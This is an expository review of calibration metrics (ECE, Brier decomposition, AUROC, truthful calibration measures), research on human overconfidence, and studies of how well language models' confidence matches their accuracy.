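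- **Resolution:** accuracy in the five bins is 30%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 85%, against 70% overall. The weighted squares are 0.016 + 0.004 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.009 = 0.030.
- **Reliability:** the squared RMS error, 0.011.

The Brier score is therefore 0.210 − 0.030 + 0.011 = 0.191. Ada has the same uncertainty, but her resolution and reliability are both zero. Miscalibration raises the other respondent's score by 0.011, but being surer of the answers that are more often right lowers it by 0.030. Chance differences in accuracy between bins also raise the resolution, but with 100 answers and five bins they would add only about 0.008 if true accuracy were the same in every bin.

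*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which means it scores better than someone who always reports the average. Ada always reports the average, so she can only match that score.

Murphy's formula still depends on the bins. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* also describes a newer version, which replaces hand-chosen bins with a rule that merges neighbouring confidence levels wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. The rule would merge no levels in the 100-answer example, because accuracy rises at every step.

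### Discrimination and the other scores

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, but ignores whether accuracy rises or falls as confidence increases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives 0% to everything true and 100% to everything false has the highest possible resolution. Its Brier score is still 1, the worst possible, because its reliability term is 1.

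AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that does take account of direction. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The 100-answer example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With ties counted as half, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,500 of them, so AUROC is 0.71.

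| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (always 70%, right on 70%) | 0 points | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Ben (always 95%, right on 70%) | 25 points | 0.273 | 0.50 |
| 100-answer example (five levels, right on 70%) | 9.3 points | 0.191 | 0.71 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the example respondent halved every figure, AUROC would stay at 0.71, even though the top level would be 50% for answers that are right 85% of the time. AUROC is therefore a good guide to which answers to check first, but it can't be used to estimate how many of them will be wrong.

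The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and depends heavily on accuracy. Someone who answers 90% of the questions correctly and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.10, far better than Ada's 0.210, despite being overconfident by 10 points. A better Brier score is therefore not evidence of better calibration, especially when two respondents differ in accuracy.

The log score is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the respondent gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The example respondent gave a probability of zero to being wrong and was wrong six times, so their log score is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by capping confidence. With a cap at 99%, the example scores 0.66 and Ada scores 0.61, so Ada is ahead. With a cap at 95%, the example scores 0.57 and Ada is behind again. The choice of cap matters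 a great deal for people because they often say they are certain.

*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves that Murphy's split into three terms works for a wide family of scores that includes squared error. Researchers who prefer another score in that family can still separate out its calibration part.

### Measures that do without bins

A tiny change in confidence can change ECE a lot if it moves answers across a bin boundary. In 2023, Błasiok and others proposed a measure that avoids this problem, called the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change to the confidence figures that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 450 wrong predictions at 52% and 550 right ones at 58%, changing every figure to 55% would be enough, so the distance is at most 3 points.

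The smooth calibration error is easier to calculate. For each answer, take the outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0) minus the confidence $c_i$, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the confidence:

$$\text{smooth error} = \max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)$$

The weight $w$ can take any value from −1 to 1, but it cannot change faster than confidence does. Between 52% and 58% confidence, for example, it can change by at most 0.06. Answers with similar confidence therefore get similar weights, with no sharp bin edge between them. For the same 1,000 predictions, the smooth error is 1.7 points.

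The calibration error of those predictions is 0.3, 1.7, up to 3 or 46.5 points, depending on how it is measured. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* describes the model as extremely miscalibrated, but by the two newer measures it is nearly calibrated. Both descriptions are defensible. A user who reads both 52% and 58% as "slightly better than even" isn't misled, since 55% of the predictions are right. But a user who noticed the pattern could tell every right prediction from every wrong one, which the stated figures don't indicate.

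### When misreporting lowers the error

A respondent who knows how the researcher will calculate ECE can sometimes lower it by misreporting. Suppose someone knows that they have a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and an 80% chance on each of another 50. If they report this truthfully, noise alone gives them an expected ECE of 5.0 points. If they report 70% on all 100 questions, all the answers go into one larger bin and the expected ECE falls to 3.6, even though their reports no longer distinguish the easier questions from the harder ones. The same misreporting worsens their expected Brier score from 0.20 to 0.21.

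Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the real probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Forecasters who learn each result before the next question have even more ways to lower their measured error, because they can adjust later reports to cancel earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) discusses this for a long series of $T$ events with the same probability. An honest forecaster's total distance from calibration grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, while a strategic forecaster can limit theirs to a power of $\log T$, which is far smaller when $T$ is large.

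*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents the first measure that is exactly truthful when all the forecasts come before the results. The measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the answers into two bins at a threshold and averages over possible thresholds. It is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If a researcher sums the differences between confidence and outcome in each bin and squares the totals, noise contributes the same expected amount however the answers are divided, so merging bins brings no advantage. A squared calibration error with equal-count bins is truthful for the same reason.

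The results so far are less clear-cut for forecasts made one at a time. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) considers a measure that takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Honest reporting is best under each rule separately, but not under this worst case. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) also works with approximate truthfulness, in which honest reporting may give a higher error than the best strategy, but only by a limited amount.

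This is a minor worry for most multiple-choice experiments, because participants rarely know the formula and a language model doesn't optimize its ECE while answering a test. The worry becomes serious when someone pays people according to their calibration error or trains a model to reduce that error.

### The case for keeping ECE

Researchers still report ECE despite its many faults, mainly because it is easy to read. It is in percentage points, like the confidence figures on the screen. A Brier score of 0.191 is hard to interpret without knowing that always stating 70% confidence would have scored 0.210. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, one of the harshest critiques of ECE, also argues for a single number that measures calibration alone, which the Brier score does not do.

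ECE is a reasonable main figure for a few thousand answers if the paper also gives the number of answers and an interval. The paper should report a measure of discrimination beside it, so that readers can recognise a respondent like Ada.

### Why open answers are harder

All these calculations depend on knowing whether each answer is right. In a multiple-choice test, this means comparing a letter with the answer key, so only mistakes in the key can cause marking errors. Open answers need a grader, whose mistakes can distort the measured calibration error. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, but the grader rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording. Measured accuracy falls to 72%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 8 percentage points.

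Confidence is also harder to define for free-text answers than for multiple-choice ones, where the probability of the letter B is a sensible measure of confidence in option B. A model can express the same free-text answer in many ways and divides its probability among them, so the probability of one particular sentence is not a sensible measure of confidence in the answer. Companies also often withhold these probabilities from users of their commercial models.

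In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by asking the tested model each question 50 times. A judge model, GPT-5.4, groups the answers by meaning, and they use the share of answers in the largest group as the tested model's confidence. If 40 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the tested model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 80%.

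The most common answer's share of the samples tends to be higher than its true share by chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average, although its true share is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. They compared both methods with the models' stated confidence for five commercial models on three sets of questions. The split-sample method had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, and stated confidence did in the other three.

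A method that gives a lower ECE doesn't necessarily measure calibration better, since the true calibration error may be high. In the paper's own analysis, the split-sample method gives a smaller error on some questions, but one that is further from the value unlimited samples would give. Any stated confidence that couldn't be extracted from a response was counted as 100%, which may have inflated the error for the stated-confidence method. GPT-5.4 was also both the judge and one of the five models compared.

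As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the share of matching answers measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer 50 times. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave matching answers 83.5% of the time on average but was right on only 48.2% of the questions. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 20 points compared with 35 for either sampling method.

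Some questions have no single right answer. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, on which careful readers often disagree. If 100 people judge the same pair of sentences and 70 say yes, a researcher can compare a model's probability for that pair directly with 70%, without using bins. Collecting 100 judgements per pair is expensive, so they also asked two or three people to rate how likely the second sentence was. These cheaper ratings put five models in the same order as the larger sets of judgements did. A model that does well on this test has matched the spread of human opinion, which could still be wrong on a factual question.

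## How well calibrated are people who answer alone?

Psychologists have mostly tested people's calibration with two-option general-knowledge questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, for example, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked students whether Solingen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants. Participants choose an answer and then rate their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty).

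Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarized the typical results. People were right about 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident. When they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on the answers they were certain of.

Some people are much better calibrated. The review by Lichtenstein and colleagues describes weather forecasters, who usually have years of practice with probabilities, as quite well calibrated. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, about a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

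Changes to the instructions have made little difference. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, tried a procedure that relied less on numbers and made participants compare how well they knew the answers to different questions, but the results looked the same. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students that people tend to be overconfident, and offered half of all the students a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. The warning had no detectable effect. The prize raised confidence slightly, mainly among unwarned students, but didn't raise accuracy.

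### The hard–easy effect

In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where accuracy was below about 75%, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, measured its size using results from 95 groups of people who had answered ordinary two-option quiz questions. A straight line fitted to these results, with accuracy as the predictor, predicts overconfidence of 20 percentage points for a group that is right half the time and underconfidence of 17 points for a group that is always right.

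The slope of the line is −0.72, so when accuracy rises by 10 points, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) falls by 7.2 points and confidence rises by only 2.8. People report more confidence on easier questions, but the increase is much too small to match the increase in accuracy.

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy, which almost any imperfection in judgement or measurement will cause. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the exact mathematical conditions and concluded that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases. Finding the effect in an experiment therefore does little to identify its cause.

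### Are the questions too tricky?

An early explanation of overconfidence was that people pick an answer and then mostly look for reasons to support it. Koriat and colleagues tested this by asking participants to write down a reason against their chosen answer. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, writing the reason reduced overconfidence by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

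Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the way questions are chosen. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a clue that usually works. For example, if only one of two large West German cities had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. Someone who relied on this clue and reported 91% confidence would be well calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random. But quiz writers tend to pick questions where the usual clue fails, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong (the answer is Rome). On a quiz full of such questions, people are as confident as usual but right less often.

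To test the theory, they gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about the populations of German cities. The city questions covered every pair in a random sample of 25 large cities, so nobody could have picked them for being tricky.

| | General-knowledge questions | City pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 71.7% |
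| Signed gap | +13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Accuracy at 100% confidence | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Overconfidence disappeared on average for the city pairs, although the students were still wrong on 9% of the answers they were certain of. Overconfidence returned when the researchers selected 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions. This shows that selection can produce overconfidence, but it doesn't show that quiz writers caused it in earlier experiments, because choosing questions that many people got wrong lowers accuracy by design.

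Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the city pairs were easier, so the hard–easy effect could explain the whole difference. They also found overconfidence when they asked about American states without selecting questions for trickiness. Accuracy was 68% on the states' populations, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels. Sieck (2007) takes this as evidence that question selection can't be the complete explanation.

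Difficulty doesn't fully explain overconfidence either. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 1987 experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the results of basketball games. The predictions were less accurate, yet people were less overconfident about them. Experimenters can't select upcoming games for their surprising results, as they can with general-knowledge questions.

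### What random error can do

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examine two findings that seem to contradict each other. Researchers who grouped judgements by the true probability and averaged people's reports had generally found underconfidence. Calibration studies, which group answers by reported confidence and average the outcomes, usually found overconfidence. Random error can produce both results because, when two quantities are imperfectly related, cases with an extreme value of one tend to have a less extreme value of the other.

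Suppose someone's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, and they answer 100 questions at each of four confidence levels: 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Half of the confidence ratings they report match their private confidence, a quarter are 10 points too high and a quarter are 10 points too low.

| Reported confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 60% |
| 60% | 75 | 63% |
| 70% | 100 | 70% |
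| 80% | 100 | 80% |
| 90% | 75 | 87% |
| 100% | 25 | 90% |

Every report of 100% comes from a private confidence level of 90%, so one in ten of these answers is wrong. The person appears underconfident at the bottom of the scale for the same reason. On a reliability diagram, this reporting error tilts the line around its middle.

In this example, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error doesn't create overall overconfidence. Near the ends of the scale it can bias the average, because reports can be wrong in only one direction. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, so any error makes the report too high, while someone who knows every answer should say 100%, so any error makes it too low. Hard questions then produce overconfidence and easy ones produce underconfidence, even though the person's private judgement is unbiased.

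Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence as random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who set out to explain it. The example supports this objection, since it tilts the calibration line but leaves the average gap between confidence and accuracy at zero. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer sees only the reported confidence. If one in ten "certain" answers is wrong, it doesn't matter to them whether the cause is biased thinking or unsteady reporting.

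### What is left after the corrections

Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the hard–easy effect comes from the ends of the scale. They fitted a model of random reporting error to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. The model predicted that this error alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

They also corrected for a second statistical problem, which arises because the same accuracy figure is used to measure difficulty and to calculate the gap. Suppose a group's confidence and long-run accuracy are both 75%, but an unlucky choice of questions lowers its measured accuracy to 70%. That bad luck makes the questions look harder and the group look overconfident by 5 points. Following Joshua Klayman and others, they split the questions in two and used one part to measure difficulty and the other to measure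 the gap.

For 35 groups who answered randomly sampled questions, the uncorrected line ran from +12 points at 50% accuracy to −14 at 100%. Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to the 17 groups from their own laboratory, and the line for those groups then ran from +3 to −6. The remaining slope, −0.20, was not statistically different from zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.07. The true slope could still be three-quarters as large as the uncorrected slope for the same 17 groups, which was −0.63.

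The difference between tricky and randomly sampled questions has held up better:

| | Groups | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions | 95 | 73% | 64% | +9 points |
| Randomly sampled questions | 35 | 73% | 72% | +1 point |

Average confidence was the same for selected and randomly sampled questions, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect. Difficulty, the basis of Griffin and Tversky's objection, explains only part of the difference in overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues compared groups with the same accuracy, about 65%, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for randomly sampled ones.

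Those 5 points are the best evidence in the review that people are overconfident on hard questions even when nobody picked the questions to be tricky. Based on the slope Juslin and colleagues estimated, reporting error would account for about 2 of the points. The double use of accuracy may account for some of the rest. Harvey also concludes that some overconfidence remains when the questions are a fair sample.

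Juslin and colleagues argue that a general bias towards overconfidence should also appear on easier questions. They found no study that used randomly sampled questions and reported significant overconfidence with accuracy above 75%. Their conclusion covers only two-option general-knowledge questions, and they leave open whether people are biased in other tasks, such as judging their own abilities. For the questions they cover, the evidence supports the claim that people don't lower their confidence enough when questions are hard or misleading, and counts against the broader claim that people are overconfident about everything they know.

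### Two options, four options and other scales

The confidence scale starts at 50% for two-option questions and 25% for four-option questions, which changes how much overconfidence is possible. Someone who guesses every answer but always reports 100% confidence is overconfident by 50 points on a two-option test and 75 points on a four-option test.

The number of options can also change the accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence. People who spread their reports evenly over the whole scale, however hard the questions are, would average 75% confidence with two options and 62.5% with four. If they were right on 70% of the questions, they would appear overconfident by 5 points with two options and underconfident by 7.5 points with four. Real respondents pay some attention to difficulty, so the shift should be smaller, but the 75% crossover from two-option experiments is probably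 too high for a four-option test like MMLU.

Some researchers let participants report less than 50% confidence on a two-option question, in case they have second thoughts after choosing. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 students a scale from 0% to 100% for this reason, but the students went below 50% on only 1.1% of their answers. On the general-knowledge questions, they were overconfident by 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 points for students whose scale started at 50%, so the shorter scale had not caused the overconfidence.

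The full scale causes more problems when people judge a single statement and report the probability that it is true. Random error then tilts the reliability diagram around 50% instead of 75%. Statements rated at 90% are true less than 90% of the time, and statements rated at 10% are true more than 10% of the time. Both count as overconfidence, since a 10% chance that a statement is true is a 90% chance that it is false. Juslin and colleagues warn that the diagram alone is not enough to distinguish this effect of the scale from real overconfidence.

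### Confidence in each answer and the estimated score

Researchers can also ask people how many questions they think they got right. A consistent person's estimate should match their average reported confidence, because someone who gives 50 answers at 70% confidence should expect 35 to be right.

After every 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their 80 students to estimate how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' confidence in their individual answers implied a score of about 33 out of 50. They estimated about 25 on average, and the true average was 26. They were overconfident about their individual answers, but their score estimates were nearly right.

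This accuracy may have been partly luck. On the city pairs, the same students estimated about 27 out of 50 when the true average was 36, so anyone who always guessed "about half" would have done nearly as well. A second experiment with 97 new students gives better evidence that people notice how hard the questions are. These are the results for the group that estimated its score after every 50 questions:

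| | General-knowledge questions | City pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 71.0% | 79.2% |
| Estimated score | 52.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy | 56.8% | 74.5% |

The score estimates rose with accuracy, but not by enough. For both sets, the estimates were too low and average confidence was too high. A person's estimate of their score therefore isn't always more accurate than their average confidence, and even an accurate estimate doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

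In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overconfidence about one's performance from excessive certainty in one's beliefs, and find that excessive certainty is more persistent. The students fit this pattern, since they were too sure of individual answers but did not overestimate their scores.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people think about cities when they judge one answer about two cities, but think about how well they did on earlier quizzes when they estimate a score. This also explains why the estimates were too low for the city pairs, which included fewer trick questions than a normal quiz.

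At the end of both experiments, the students estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level were right. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100%" answers were right, although they had been instructed that their confidence should match the percentage right. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

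The first experiment shows how good these estimates were, with both sets of questions combined:

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Students' estimate of their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,178 | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| 51–60% | 4,036 | 63.3% | 53.7% |
| 61–70% | 3,506 | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| 71–80% | 2,950 | 70.1% | 64.3% |
| 81–90% | 2,534 | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| 91–99% | 1,629 | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| 100% | 5,166 | 88.8% | 93.0% |

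If each confidence range is represented by its midpoint, the ECE is 7.4 points, but the signed gap is only +1.2 because overconfidence at the top of the scale and underconfidence at the bottom nearly cancel out. Replacing each confidence level with the students' own estimate of their accuracy at that level would cut the gap at 100% confidence from 11 points to 4. The ECE would fall only to 5.9 points, because the students still underestimated how often their guesses and other low-confidence answers were right.

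## How well calibrated are language models that answer alone?

Language models tend to be overconfident, and like people, they are most overconfident on questions that are hard for them. The size of the calibration error depends heavily on how the researcher obtains the confidence figure, because one model can give different figures for the same answer.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by its option probabilities, its stated percentages, the agreement among its repeated answers, or a method called P(True). For P(True), they show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability the model assigns to the token "true".

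Suppose a model answers immediately, with a probability of 55% for B and 45% for C. If the computer draws each answer at random from these probabilities, about 55 of 100 answers will be B, so the agreement matches the option probability. But researchers often set the computer to pick the most probable token every time. All 100 answers will then be B and the agreement will be 100%, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

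A stated percentage is text the model generates, so it need not match the option probabilities. Models also tend to state round numbers, as people do. On one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study of 11 models, the ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, while fewer than 1% of the option probabilities in the study were multiples of 5%.

Written reasoning also makes option probabilities and stated percentages disagree. If a model has just written that the answer should be C, the letter C will get a probability close to 100% whether or not the reasoning is sound. For this reason, the study of 11 models, which was meant to judge calibration by both measures, moved the option probabilities to an appendix. For the three models with usable probabilities, the two measures gave similar calibration errors, usually slightly lower for the stated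 percentages.

### Is this answer right, or is the model usually right?

A model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so its confidence can refer to two things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which compares it with how often the model would be right over many attempts at the question.

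Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of attempts and reports 70% confidence every time. Its confidence matches its ability on that question exactly but, like Ada's constant 70%, doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A perfect judge of single answers would report 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one. If confidence stays the same between attempts, the average squared error for single answers equals the capability error (the squared gap between confidence and the success rate) plus the variation in correctness between attempts, as in a single bin of Murphy's formula. In this example, the capability error is zero and the error for single answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

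Someone reading a single answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be correct, while someone deciding how many attempts to pay for needs the model's success rate across attempts. For example, a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 76% chance of getting at least one of four independent attempts right.

To measure capability calibration, Yang and colleagues had three fairly small models attempt each question 100 times. They also asked each model, without showing it an answer, for the probability that it could answer correctly. The figures below are average squared differences between that probability and the measured success rate, so lower is better. GPQA is a harder exam than MMLU.

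| | MMLU, stated confidence | MMLU, random numbers | GPQA, stated confidence | GPQA, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.156 | 0.257 | 0.267 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.126 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.080 | 0.302 | 0.107 | 0.239 |

On GPQA, two of the three models would have done better by reporting random numbers between 0 and 1. The best method also varied. When the researchers adapted P(True) to ask whether the model could answer the question, Olmo's error was higher than with stated confidence on MMLU (0.245) but lower on GPQA (0.152). These figures leave out the variation between attempts, so they look better than ordinary Brier scores and aren't comparable with them.

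### What post-training does

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration on MMLU got worse after post-training. But according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only in chat format, where markers in the text separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The format itself could therefore have caused the worse calibration.

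They therefore used option probabilities to test three versions of each of six models on MMLU: the base model before post-training, and the post-trained model with and without the chat format.

| | Base model: accuracy | Base model: ECE | Post-trained, plain text: ECE | Post-trained, chat format: ECE | Post-trained, chat format: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 6.6 points | 11.8 points | 16.7 points | 69.1% |
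| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 5.7 points | 8.0 points | 10.9 points | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 4.3 points | 24.0 points | 24.2 points | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 4.0 points | 11.3 points | 13.7 points | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 6.2 points | 38.4 points | 42.1 points | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 10.3 points | 22.3 points | 24.5 points | 74.5% |

The average ECE rises from 6 points to 19 with post-training, and to 22 when the chat format is added. Post-training accounts for most of the increase, although it also makes every model more accurate.

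Most of the accuracies in the table are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used 285 questions, or five from each of the 57 subjects. With so few answers split across ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of 4 or 5 points by chance, so several of the base models may be close to perfectly calibrated.

The second detail is the scoring method. The paper describes scoring all four options, but the figures look like scores for the chosen answer alone. Gemma 3 (4B) answered 58% of the questions correctly in chat format. Even with 100% confidence in every answer, its error would be only 21 points over all four options, compared with 42 on the chosen answers alone. The table gives 42. The comparison between versions holds either way, but if the figures do describe the chosen answers, doubling them would overstate how overconfident the models are in the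 answers that users see.

This experiment can't show which stage of post-training worsens calibration. The comparison of three Mistral-7B versions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests that it is the stage that trains on people's preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations from 2025 that are consistent with this. One is that the programs that score answers during training give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. The other is that training on preferences concentrates probability on the preferred answer without accounting for the alternatives. If a model's probabilities for two options changed from 60% and 40% to 95% and 5%, it would give the same answer with the same accuracy but far more confidence.

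### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked models directly for their confidence. They showed a model a four-option question with one option presented as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

The models' confidence in the same answer was higher when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with stated percentages and 27 points with phrases such as "somewhat high". ECE was also worse for these answers, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the experiment, showed the same pattern, with an ECE 8 to 11 points higher for such answers.

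The researchers call this ownership bias. In their explanation, the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. The result is surprising because language models also tend to agree with their users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

Only one option can be right, so the confidence figures for the four options should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the assistant's messages and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's. The models therefore tended to be overconfident that an answer was right, even when it came from the user.

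The experiment measures the effect of apparent authorship, since the model would usually not have chosen three of the four answers shown as its own. Ownership bias also can't explain most of the rise in ECE in the MMLU table, because the largest rise came from post-training alone, when the model chose a letter and the prompt contained no earlier answer.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

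The study of 11 models measured the stated confidence of models released in 2024 and 2025. The prompts asked for a short explanation and then a probability for the answer or for every option. ECE used ten equal-width bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

Four of the six sets are multiple choice or true/false. These are the averages over all 11 models:

| | Options | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
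|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 4 | 96% | 91% | −5 points | 7 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 4 | 94% | 82% | −12 points | 15 points |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 2 | 82% | 92% | +10 points | 11 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 5 | 59% | 84% | +25 points | 30 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easy sets and overconfident on the two harder ones, the same hard–easy pattern found in people. Accuracy was 38 points higher on the science questions than on the logic puzzles, but confidence was only 7 points higher.

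The logic puzzles also show that difficulty depends on which model is answering. Four models answered more than 95% of them correctly, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% correct, with an average confidence of 78%. The two groups therefore differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence.

The results for the different question sets aren't strictly comparable, though. The study kept only questions to which all 11 models gave a usable reply, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. Models also gave one confidence rating per question for BoolQ but divided 100% among the options for the other three sets. A model that gives a few points to each wrong option will look less confident, which may explain some of the underconfidence on the easy sets.

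A new test called LifeEval avoids these problems by varying only the difficulty. The model guesses an American's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so luck doesn't affect the accuracy.

For guesses that had to be within one year, the models reported 34% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being correct was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they reported 81% and the actual probability was 92%. This evidence for a hard–easy effect is in one way better than that from most studies of people, because the life tables measure difficulty independently of the answers. The ends of the confidence scale could still contribute to the effect, as they do in people.

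### Reasoning models and chat models

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were chat models. The two groups were almost equally accurate on LifeEval (54% and 53%), but average ECE was 4 points for the reasoning models and 15 for the chat models.

The study also measured how quickly overconfidence grew as the questions became harder, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't fall at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from Anthropic, had a slope of 1.00, and its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

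Some reasoning models may have recalled the life tables from memory. Another language model, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. It found almost none in the answers from two Claude Sonnet models. Their ECEs of 4 and 6 points were still lower than the best chat model's 8.5, so memory doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

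The advantage of reasoning models is less clear on the other sets. Average ECE on the science questions was 6 points for reasoning models and 7 for chat models. On the logic puzzles it was 19 and 40, but calibration there was more closely related to how well a model solved the puzzles than to its type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the chat group, solved 97% of them and had an ECE of 4 points. The two Claude Sonnet models, in the reasoning group, each solved fewer than half and had ECEs of 33 and 39.

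### What the options themselves do

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look much better calibrated than it is when users ask open questions. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models the same questions twice, first without options and then with the right answer and three wrong ones to choose from.

| | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
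|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on SimpleQA (hard) | 35% | 45.0 points | 73% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA | 8% | 75.0 points | 47% | 32.0 points |
| GPT-4o on TriviaQA (easy) | 90% | 7.1 points | 96% | 8.3 points |

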